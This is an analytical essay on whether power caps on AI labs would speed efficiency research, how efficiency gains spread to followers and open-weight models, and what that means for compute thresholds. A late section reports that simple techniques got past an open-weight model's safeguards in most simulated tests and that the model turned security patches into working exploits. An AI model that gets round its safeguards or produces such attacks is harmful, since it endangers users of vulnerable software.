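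### Researchers in place of experiments

A lab short of computing could hire more researchers and have them choose experiments more carefully. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates how well this works from 2014–2024 data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. It examines whether labs used more computing per employee when computing became cheaper relative to salaries.

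Their main model gives an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which means researchers and computing replace each other easily. Their alternative model gives −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that labs need researchers and experiments in fixed proportions.

The models disagree because they measure computing differently. The main one counts operations. These became much cheaper relative to salaries, and labs bought many more of them per employee, as they would if computing could replace people. The alternative counts experiments close to the size of the lab's largest models:

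number of experiments = x × research computing / training computing

Here *x* is how many times smaller an experiment can be than the model it informs. If researchers can predict a large model's behaviour from one a thousandth of the size, *x* is 1,000. Because the largest models grew so quickly, each near-frontier experiment became more expensive relative to salaries. Labs kept paying for these experiments, as they would if hiring more researchers could not make up for running fewer experiments.

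The data cannot show which model is right. There are only 27 observations, one for each lab and year. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed that it was always a third of training computing, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption keeps the number of near-frontier experiments constant, so the alternative model reveals little about what happens when experiments become scarce. It also conflicts with the later estimate that final runs took only 10 per cent of OpenAI's research computing.

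Under the alternative model, a power cap that freezes both research and training computing would not slow a lab's research. The ratio between the two would stay the same, so the lab could run as many near-frontier experiments as before. Hiring more people, however, would hardly speed up the research.

People who work on AI also disagree about how serious a constraint computing is. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), participants in 11 interviews raised computing as a limiting factor. Some saw it as an engineering problem that more investment could solve, and others as a possible physical barrier to explosive progress.

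Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, call the evidence mixed and list ways around a shortage of experiments. Researchers could get better at predicting large-scale results from small tests, design experiments that use less computing power, or work on ideas that need few or no experiments. Alibaba's team has already saved computing power by testing ideas on a smaller model.

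### AI agents need power too

Labs increasingly use AI agents for research. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that AI completed 26 per cent of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1 per cent in March. If agents could do all of a researcher's job, a lab under a power cap could expand its research staff without hiring anyone.

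The agents themselves would need little electricity. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10¹³ tokens a day and that an AI system uses about 500,000 tokens for a day of research. Once AI systems are as good as expert researchers, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million of them (between 2 million and 200 million). Even if generating those tokens took all of the 1.9 GW of computing capacity that OpenAI reported for 2025, each AI researcher would draw only about 95 watts, or 950 watts if there were 2 million of them. By comparison, a single H100 needs about 1,700 watts, including its share of the site's overheads.

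The AI researchers' experiments would need far more power. Giving each of the 20 million researchers eight H100s would take about 280 GW, roughly nine times what all the AI chips sold as of 2025 need. A lab under a power cap could thus run far more AI researchers than it could supply with power for experiments. The extra researchers would help only if careful thought can replace experiments, and Whitfill and Wu could not settle whether it can.

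Agents already compete with experiments for computing. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's statement in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. They also describe a test by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in which agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars on computing per run. Human researchers kept finding improvements, at roughly $2,500 in labour for each 1 per cent improvement.

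### How much faster efficiency would have to improve

The power used by frontier training runs has grown 2.2× a year, according to an analysis by Epoch AI and EPRI, an electricity research institute. To make up for a freeze in power, a lab would therefore need to multiply its usual yearly efficiency gain by 2.2, slightly more than the doubling in the earlier example. A lab that usually gains 3× a year would need to gain 6.6×.

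The shortfall compounds. The table shows how much more efficient the lab must become, beyond its ordinary progress, for three measures of past growth in power. The slowest and fastest growth rates are also from Epoch AI.

| Growth in power before the freeze | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier training, doubling every year | 2× | 4× | 8× | 32× |
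| Frontier training, 2.2× a year | 2.2× | 4.8× | 10.6× | 52× |
| Largest data centre, doubling every 10 months | 2.3× | 5.3× | 12× | 64× |

Epoch AI and EPRI expect the largest training runs in 2030 to draw between 4 and 16 GW. A lab limited to 1 GW for training would need methods 4 to 16 times as efficient as its rivals' to match them using the same type of chip.

These calculations assume that the lab's ordinary progress continues. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model what happens if it does not. In their main model, computing for experiments is the only input to algorithmic research, and ideas become harder to find as algorithms improve. After an adjustment period of some months, this gives

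growth rate of algorithmic efficiency = (λ/β) × growth rate of experiment computing

The parameter λ measures how strongly research responds to more experiments, and β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. If the computing power used for experiments grows half as fast, algorithmic efficiency also grows half as fast.

Epoch AI estimates that frontier training compute has grown about 5× a year since 2020 (90 per cent interval 4× to 6×). Without the 2.2× from extra power, growth falls to 2.3× a year, which is about half as fast on a logarithmic scale. If experiment computing slows by the same amount, algorithmic progress drops from 3× a year to 1.75×.

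Whitfill and colleagues also sketch a version in which researchers matter too. The middle row below weights researchers and experiments equally and assumes the number of researchers keeps tripling each year, the rate Cunningham and colleagues use. Effective compute was growing 15× a year before the freeze.

| What drives algorithmic progress | Algorithmic gain per year under the freeze | Growth in effective compute | Speed-up needed to stay on trend, in doublings per year |
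|---|---|---|---|
| Only inputs that the cap does not affect | 3× | 6.8× | 1.7 times as fast |
| Researchers and experiments equally | 2.2× | 5× | 2.4 times |
| Experiments only | 1.75× | 4× | 3.4 times |

In the worst case, the lab would have to more than triple the pace of its algorithmic research while the cap held that research back. All three rows are somewhat optimistic, because part of the remaining 2.3× comes from lengthening training runs and using less precise numbers, neither of which can continue indefinitely. The lab could protect its research by taking power from serving customers, though it would lose revenue.

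There is little direct evidence for the bottom row. Whitfill and colleagues tested their model on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, and found that the length of task a model could complete increased fairly regularly with the size of its training run. This supports the link between training compute and capability, but not the assumption that experiments alone drive algorithmic progress. Whitfill and Wu's alternative model points to the top row instead, because in that model a lab does not need bigger experiments if its largest models stop growing.

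AI systems that do research could also change the result by making themselves more efficient. In Tadepalli's model, better efficiency lets the same chips run more of these systems, which then find further improvements. The model holds both computing and human staff fixed, so it describes a lab under a very strict cap. For progress to keep accelerating, each doubling of cumulative research effort has to more than double efficiency. Tadepalli's central estimate is that each doubling of effort produces 1.07 doublings of efficiency, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.45 to 2.52. AI must also take over research tasks fast enough, because tasks in the model substitute poorly for one another (an elasticity of 0.61), so those left to humans hold back the rest. Progress accelerates in 49 per cent of the simulations.

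This result is too favourable to a capped lab, because the model includes only the computing that runs AI researchers and leaves out the computing their experiments need. Chan and colleagues report higher estimates of the return to research, between 1.2 and 1.9, but those estimates come from years when computing was growing rapidly. Chan and colleagues warn that the return would be lower if computing were fixed.

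Such an acceleration does not seem to have started. Cunningham and colleagues roughly calculate that it would require each extra point on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities to raise research productivity by 15 per cent. Since early 2025, each point has raised it by about 9 per cent, even if Anthropic's engineers were right that AI made them four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' estimate is very likely too high.

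## Whether the resulting efficiency gains are easy to copy

Efficiency gains at a lab with limited electricity can also help the companies behind it. If the lab finds a way to train the same model with half the operations, a smaller company with all the electricity it needs could use the method too. Gains from better chips or a better building help only companies that can pay for them.

### The access effect and the performance effect

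*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two consequences of rising efficiency. The access effect is that a given level of performance gets cheaper, so more people and companies can reach it. Training a model to classify a standard set of images with 93 per cent accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. The performance effect is that the same budget buys higher performance.

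They write a model's performance *p* as

p = f_a(f_h(i))

where *i* is the money spent on training, f_h converts money into operations, and f_a converts operations into performance. Cheaper chips raise f_h and better algorithms raise f_a. Either improvement produces both effects.

The example has three actors with different budgets: a large investor trying to lead the field, a secondary actor with a moderate budget, and an individual with very little. At first none of them can train a model with a new ability, Capability X. As efficiency improves, the large investor reaches X first, then the secondary actor, and finally the individual. By then the same improvements have taken the large investor far beyond X, so it keeps its lead even though all three now have the ability.

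The lead shrinks if performance has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99 per cent accurate since the early 2000s, so a bigger budget now improves them little. Language models do not seem to have reached such a ceiling. According to the newsletter Interconnects, the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, so open models are always catching up.

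The example assumes that budgets stay constant, that every actor benefits from every improvement, and that actors can use only models they train themselves. In practice, leading companies have raised their budgets faster than others and kept some of their methods secret, which widens the gap. But others can use a model without training their own if its developer sells access to it or publishes its parameters.

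Pilz and colleagues measure efficiency per dollar, whereas a lab with limited power wants more capability per megawatt. Running twice as many chips at lower speed can produce about 1.3 times as much output from the same power, so each unit of output needs about 1.5 times as many chips. That suits a rich lab with no spare electricity, but a follower with spare electricity and little money would lose by copying it, so this kind of gain has no access effect.

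### What a copier needs

| What the copier needs | Example | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| A published idea | The Muon training method | Engineers and computing power to test it |
| Secret know-how or data | Training on feedback from a product's users | Too few users, and no description of the method |
| Software written for one type of chip | DeepSeek's way of keeping 8-bit sums accurate on Nvidia chips | Rewriting it for other chips |
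| Chips on general sale | 4-bit arithmetic on Nvidia's GB200 | Money and export controls |
| A purpose-built site | Liquid-cooled racks supplied with 800-volt direct current | A new building and its power supply |

Published ideas are the easiest to copy. Moonshot and DeepSeek, for example, both adopted Muon. However, a small lab that copies an idea may gain less from it than the leading lab does, because some methods help more as training runs get larger.

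Secret methods spread more slowly. OpenAI described GPT-2's architecture, data and algorithms in 2019, but disclosed almost none of this about GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues expect such knowledge to spread through leaks, employees who change companies, and independent discovery. Data can be harder to obtain than a method. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed labs could gain an advantage by training directly on feedback from their users. A rival that knew how to do this would still need users to provide the feedback.

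Software written for one chip is a smaller obstacle to copying. A lab with different chips would have to adapt DeepSeek's 8-bit method, but DeepSeek reportedly lost very little performance when it moved away from Nvidia's software.

A follower can benefit from new hardware by renting it. Google and Amazon rent out chips they designed, though Pilz and colleagues think the companies' own teams probably pay less and get the chips earlier. Renting also gives a follower the use of a purpose-built site, but the owner has little reason to pass on the site's savings while computing capacity is scarce.

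A power cap specifically encourages savings from slower chips, early replacement and better cooling, which depend mostly on hardware and buildings. Better algorithms are easier to copy, but labs have strong reasons to look for them even without a cap. The extra progress from a cap is therefore probably harder to copy than efficiency progress in general.

### Shared and proprietary efficiency

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, estimated how much of models' efficiency is common to the whole field and how much belongs to particular developers. They collected 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They estimated each model's training compute as six operations per parameter per token of training text, and fitted the equation

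log-odds of the score = constant + β × log₁₀(training compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio between the score and its shortfall from 100 per cent. The period effect captures progress shared by all developers, and the developer effect captures a company's lasting advantage. The remainder captures what is specific to one model.

They found that β was 0.789, so ten times as much compute raises the log-odds by about 0.79. This makes it possible to express the other effects as amounts of compute. The period effect for July 2024 to March 2025 was 0.692, which gives

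10^(0.692/0.789) ≈ 7.5

Shared progress had therefore cut the compute needed for a given score 7.5-fold since the first period, October 2022 to September 2023. That is about 3.4× a year between the midpoints of the two periods, close to the 3× estimate from pretraining. But the reduction had already reached 7.8-fold in the period in between, so the data show no further shared progress after that.

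Differences between developers were larger. A typical small developer needed 60.5 times as much compute as Microsoft, the most efficient developer, to reach the same score, but only 2.3 times as much as DeepSeek, despite DeepSeek's reputation for efficiency. The estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic were too uncertain to establish any advantage. Efficiency also varied among models from the same company, with a 41-fold difference between the 90th and 10th percentiles.

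Proprietary methods mattered more for small, efficient models than for frontier models. The table breaks down the rise in the best score, from 30 per cent for Meta's Llama 2 70B to 85 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, and the fall in the compute needed to score at least 15 per cent. Nvidia's Minitron 4B reached that threshold with 50 times less compute than Google's Flan-UL2.

| Contribution to the change in log-odds | Best model | Smallest model scoring at least 15% |
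|---|---|---|
| Training compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer's own methods | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Features of the individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total | +2.5 | +0.1 |

Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90 per cent of performance at the frontier to training compute. Among the small models they studied, developers' own methods contributed slightly more to performance than shared progress did.

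The frontier result depends on an uncertain outside estimate that GPT-4.5's training took about 4 × 10²⁷ operations, 40 times Ostrovsky's figure for a recent leading run. If it took only 10²⁶, compute would account for about two-thirds of the improvement in the best score instead of more than all of it. Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without such estimates, and compute was still the main driver of progress at the frontier. They left out reasoning models, whose progress may depend more on secret training methods.

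The small-model result has a different weakness, which is that its compute figure can leave out much of the work behind the model. Nvidia made Minitron 4B by cutting down a larger model and training the result on the larger one's outputs. Mertens and colleagues count such teacher models as part of a developer's secret sauce. A follower copying the gain would need a strong teacher as well as the method.

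If these results are right, a follower that learned all of the leader's methods would still trail at the frontier for lack of compute. Secrecy would do more to slow the spread of small, efficient models. A lab with limited electricity especially needs these models because they let it serve more customers with the same power.

### Whether followers catch up with the frontier

Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, ask whether a developer with a small, fixed budget can eventually match leaders whose spending keeps growing. If both start with effective compute C₀, after *t* years they have

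follower: (g_a × g_h)ᵗ × C₀

leader: (g_i × g_a × g_h)ᵗ × C₀

Here g_a is the yearly improvement in algorithms and data, g_h is the improvement in hardware per dollar, and g_i is the growth in the leader's spending. The leader's advantage in effective compute keeps growing, but its advantage in capability depends on how one measures capability.

Fogelson and colleagues prove that the gap between leader and follower eventually disappears on any measure with an upper limit, provided that more compute never lowers the score. On a test scored out of 100, for example, the leader runs out of room to improve and the follower catches up. On a measure without a limit, the gap disappears only if the measure grows more slowly than log(log(compute)), under a mild condition on its shape. Many measures without a limit grow faster than that, including the length of the tasks an AI model can complete, so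 the leader stays ahead on them.

Two measures of the same ability can therefore lead to opposite conclusions. Fogelson and colleagues calculate that halving a model's error rate takes about 90 times as much training compute. Suppose a follower always has one-ninetieth of the leader's effective compute, and so makes errors at twice the leader's rate on each step of a task. The table shows the two models now and after both have increased their effective compute 8,100-fold, which halves their error rates twice.

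| | Leader now | Follower now | Leader later | Follower later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate per step | 1% | 2% | 0.25% | 0.5% |
| Success on a 10-step task | 90.4% | 81.7% | 97.5% | 95.1% |
| Longest task with a 50% chance of success | 69 steps | 34 steps | 277 steps | 138 steps |

The gap between the leader's model and the cheaper one shrinks from 8.7 percentage points to 2.4 on the 10-step task, but grows from 35 steps to 139 when measured by the longest task each can complete. Customers who only need short tasks done can soon use the cheaper model, but a company that wants to hand over whole projects still has reason to pay for the leader's.

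Chess illustrates the same difference. A cheap smartphone can now beat the world champion, so making a chess program stronger no longer helps it beat people, though it still helps it beat other programs.

Convergence may also take a long time, and the gap on a bounded measure can widen before it narrows. Secret methods slow the follower, but the follower still catches up on bounded measures as long as some progress is shared. A power cap on the leader would reduce g_i. If the leader's compute stopped growing faster than the follower's, the leader's advantage in effective compute would stop widening, but it could keep its lead on unbounded measures.

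### How far behind open-weight models are

Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, so followers can get a leader's abilities without paying for training. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on Artificial Analysis's Progress Index. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, up from 64 when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

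The average lag on Epoch AI's general index was four months in the first part of 2026, which *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes as slightly wider than in October 2025.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured a longer lag in cybersecurity. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested Zhipu's GLM-5.2 on 70 short tasks and on simulated attacks against whole networks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released four months earlier, and on the longest simulation it matched one released almost seven months earlier. AISI had found lags of 6 to 10 months in 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a similar lag for Zhipu's newer GLM-5.3 on Epoch AI's index of cyber capabilities.

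| Domain and measure | When | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| General capability, Raschka | December 2026 | 93 days |
| General capability, Epoch AI | First part of 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Cybersecurity, AISI | Mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Cybersecurity, Barry | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

These figures compare public releases. Raschka points out that closed labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the true lag could be longer.

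A short lag does not mean that small developers can train such models. If frontier effective compute grows 15× a year, a 93-day lag amounts to a factor of about two. Yet Lin Junyang estimated that American labs have 10 to 100 times as much compute as Chinese ones. Chinese labs may spend a larger share of their compute on their best models, or catch up with methods and data from other labs. Some followers also train on stronger models' outputs. However, *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026) notes that Moonshot kept improving after American labs had strengthened their defences against this.

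### When a small follower reaches the leader's present level

Suppose a follower has one-hundredth of the leader's computing power and never gets more. It reaches the leader's present level once its methods are 100 times as efficient as the leader's are now. If it starts with the same methods and its efficiency improves by a factor of *g* each year, this takes

years = ln(100) / ln(g)

If efficiency improves 3× a year, the follower needs 4.2 years. If a power cap on the leader speeds up research and everyone can copy the results, so that shared efficiency improves 5× a year, the follower needs 2.9 years.

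| What happens to efficiency | Follower's gain per year | Years to reach the leader's present level |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary shared progress | 3× | 4.2 |
| The cap speeds up shared progress | 5× | 2.9 |
| The extra gain works only on frontier hardware | 3× | 4.2 |
| Half of ordinary progress stays secret | 1.7× | 8.4 |
| The cap slows shared research | 1.75× | 8.2 |

If the extra gain works only on frontier hardware, the follower does not reach the leader's present abilities any sooner. Only the leader improves 5× a year, so after 4.2 years it has about 850 times its present effective compute instead of 100 times, and its advantage over the follower is larger.

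The "half" in the fourth row means half of the yearly improvement on a logarithmic scale, roughly the split that Mertens and colleagues found for small models. That row assumes the follower discovers nothing on its own. The last row uses the earlier worst case, in which algorithmic research depends entirely on experiments. If followers rely on ideas from the leading labs, a cap on those labs could delay the followers by four years.

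Cheaper chips would bring all these dates forward. If the follower can buy 49 per cent more performance for the same money each year, which is the recent trend for AI chips, the first date comes after 3.1 years instead of 4.2, and the second after 2.3 instead of 2.9.

### When the cap limits only the leader

A power cap can help followers catch up even if it produces no new methods. A leader that needs another gigawatt may wait years for it, while a follower that needs 10 MW can probably find room in an existing data centre.

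Suppose the follower starts 100 times behind the leader in effective compute. Both companies' computing power has been growing 5× a year, including a factor of 2.2 from extra electricity, and their algorithms improve 3× a year. The follower then reaches the leader's present level in 1.7 years. Freezing the leader's electricity doesn't change that date, because it depends only on the follower's own growth, but the leader is then 26 times ahead instead of 100.

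The lead shrinks to about nine times after three years and two times after five. But the follower cannot avoid the electricity shortage indefinitely. If the leader started with 1 GW and the follower with 10 MW, the follower would need about 106 MW after three years and 515 MW after five. By then it would probably be waiting for a grid connection too.

### Whether a capped lab would publish its methods

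Jin and colleagues suggest that uncertain access to American technology gave Chinese labs a reason to release their models, because outside developers could then improve them. Open release also attracts users whom a lab lacks the capacity to serve.

A power-capped American lab would gain less from open release. It has customers who pay for access, and a free copy of its best model would let rival companies sell the same service from their own data centres. Open release could still reach customers the lab lacks the power to serve, but the lab would earn little from them.

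An industry-wide cap also makes secrecy more valuable. A rival that lacks an efficient method can normally buy more computing power instead, but the cap prevents this. If only one lab knows how to serve 10 per cent more customers from the same megawatts, its rivals cannot easily match that advantage by spending more. If the lab publishes the method, every rival can serve more customers, and competition passes much of the benefit on to those customers.

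Some companies would still have reason to share. A chip maker sells more hardware if it publishes software that makes its chips more efficient, and a cloud company can earn money when customers run open models on its servers. A lab may also publish part of a method to attract researchers or to persuade chip makers to support it. These are stronger reasons to share tools and smaller models than to share a lab's newest training methods.

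### What faster spread would do to compute thresholds

Governments use training compute to decide which AI models need closer attention. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has high-impact capabilities, and imposes extra duties such as risk assessment and incident reporting. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that this rule relies on developers to report their own figures, as did a US reporting requirement revoked in January 2025.

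Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability while staying below a fixed compute threshold. To keep covering a given capability, a regulator would have to cut the threshold tenfold every 2.1 years if efficiency improved 3× a year, or every 1.4 years if it improved 5× a year. Yet Ansari cites a proposal to raise the European threshold to 10²⁶. Raising it makes sense if the regulator wants to cover only the largest models, but it lets more developers reach today's dangerous capabilities without being regulated.

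Smaller training runs are also harder to detect. At 40 per cent utilisation, a run of 10²⁵ operations needs about 3,300 H100 chips for 90 days and draws about 5.6 MW. If algorithms become 100 times as efficient, 33 chips drawing 56 kW can produce an equally capable model in the same time. Ansari lists electricity monitoring among the tools available now, but it works best for large clusters.

More efficient chips use less electricity per operation, which makes a training run harder to detect from its power use. They do not change how many operations a model needs, so a threshold counted in operations can stay where it is. A power cap therefore weakens such thresholds less if it mainly leads to better hardware than if it leads to better algorithms.

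*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) considers an international agreement that would prohibit training above a threshold and move large groups of chips into monitored data centres. Algorithmic progress would force governments to lower the threshold and monitor ever smaller clusters. Barnett thinks the approach would probably become unworkable if a single consumer chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model. The agreement would therefore also restrict research that makes general-purpose AI more capable. A government that capped electricity to slow AI without restricting such research might encourage discoveries that weaken its other controls.

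### The leaders' head start

Pilz and colleagues reply that large investors will usually encounter dangerous capabilities first, and can use the time before others catch up to prepare defences. Governments can also concentrate their oversight on those few companies, at least for a while.

This happened with cyberattack capabilities in 2026. In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated attacks on its own, and gave access only to selected defenders. A comparable open-weight model, GLM-5.3, appeared about five months later. By then, the defenders had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 per cent of the time. Anthropic competes with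 GLM-5.3's developer, but AISI had also found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of earlier open-weight models.

Finding a vulnerability doesn't protect users until they install the fix. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks before users had received them, at roughly $1,000 per release. By late October, so many serious vulnerabilities had been found that people were calling the month "Black October", and Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, expects repairing them to take a long time. The harm to ordinary people was less clear. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports polls from June and September that found no detectable rise in the share of American adults affected by cyber incidents, though they came too early to show October's effects.

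A head start is worth less where attack is easier than defence. For example, Pilz and colleagues say that even a very good model for predicting how proteins behave might not find a cure for a toxic agent that somebody designed with a weaker model. Specialised models can also take little compute to train. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, took about 10²⁰ operations, a hundred-thousandth of the European threshold.

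A power cap on the leading labs would delay when they first encounter a new danger, but could leave less time before it spreads. If a follower's effective compute grows 15× a year, defenders have 1.7 years when the leader is 100-fold ahead, but only 1.2 years if the cap reduces that lead to 26-fold. The capped lab would also have less electricity for defensive work, since running models to search for vulnerabilities would take power from research or paying customers.
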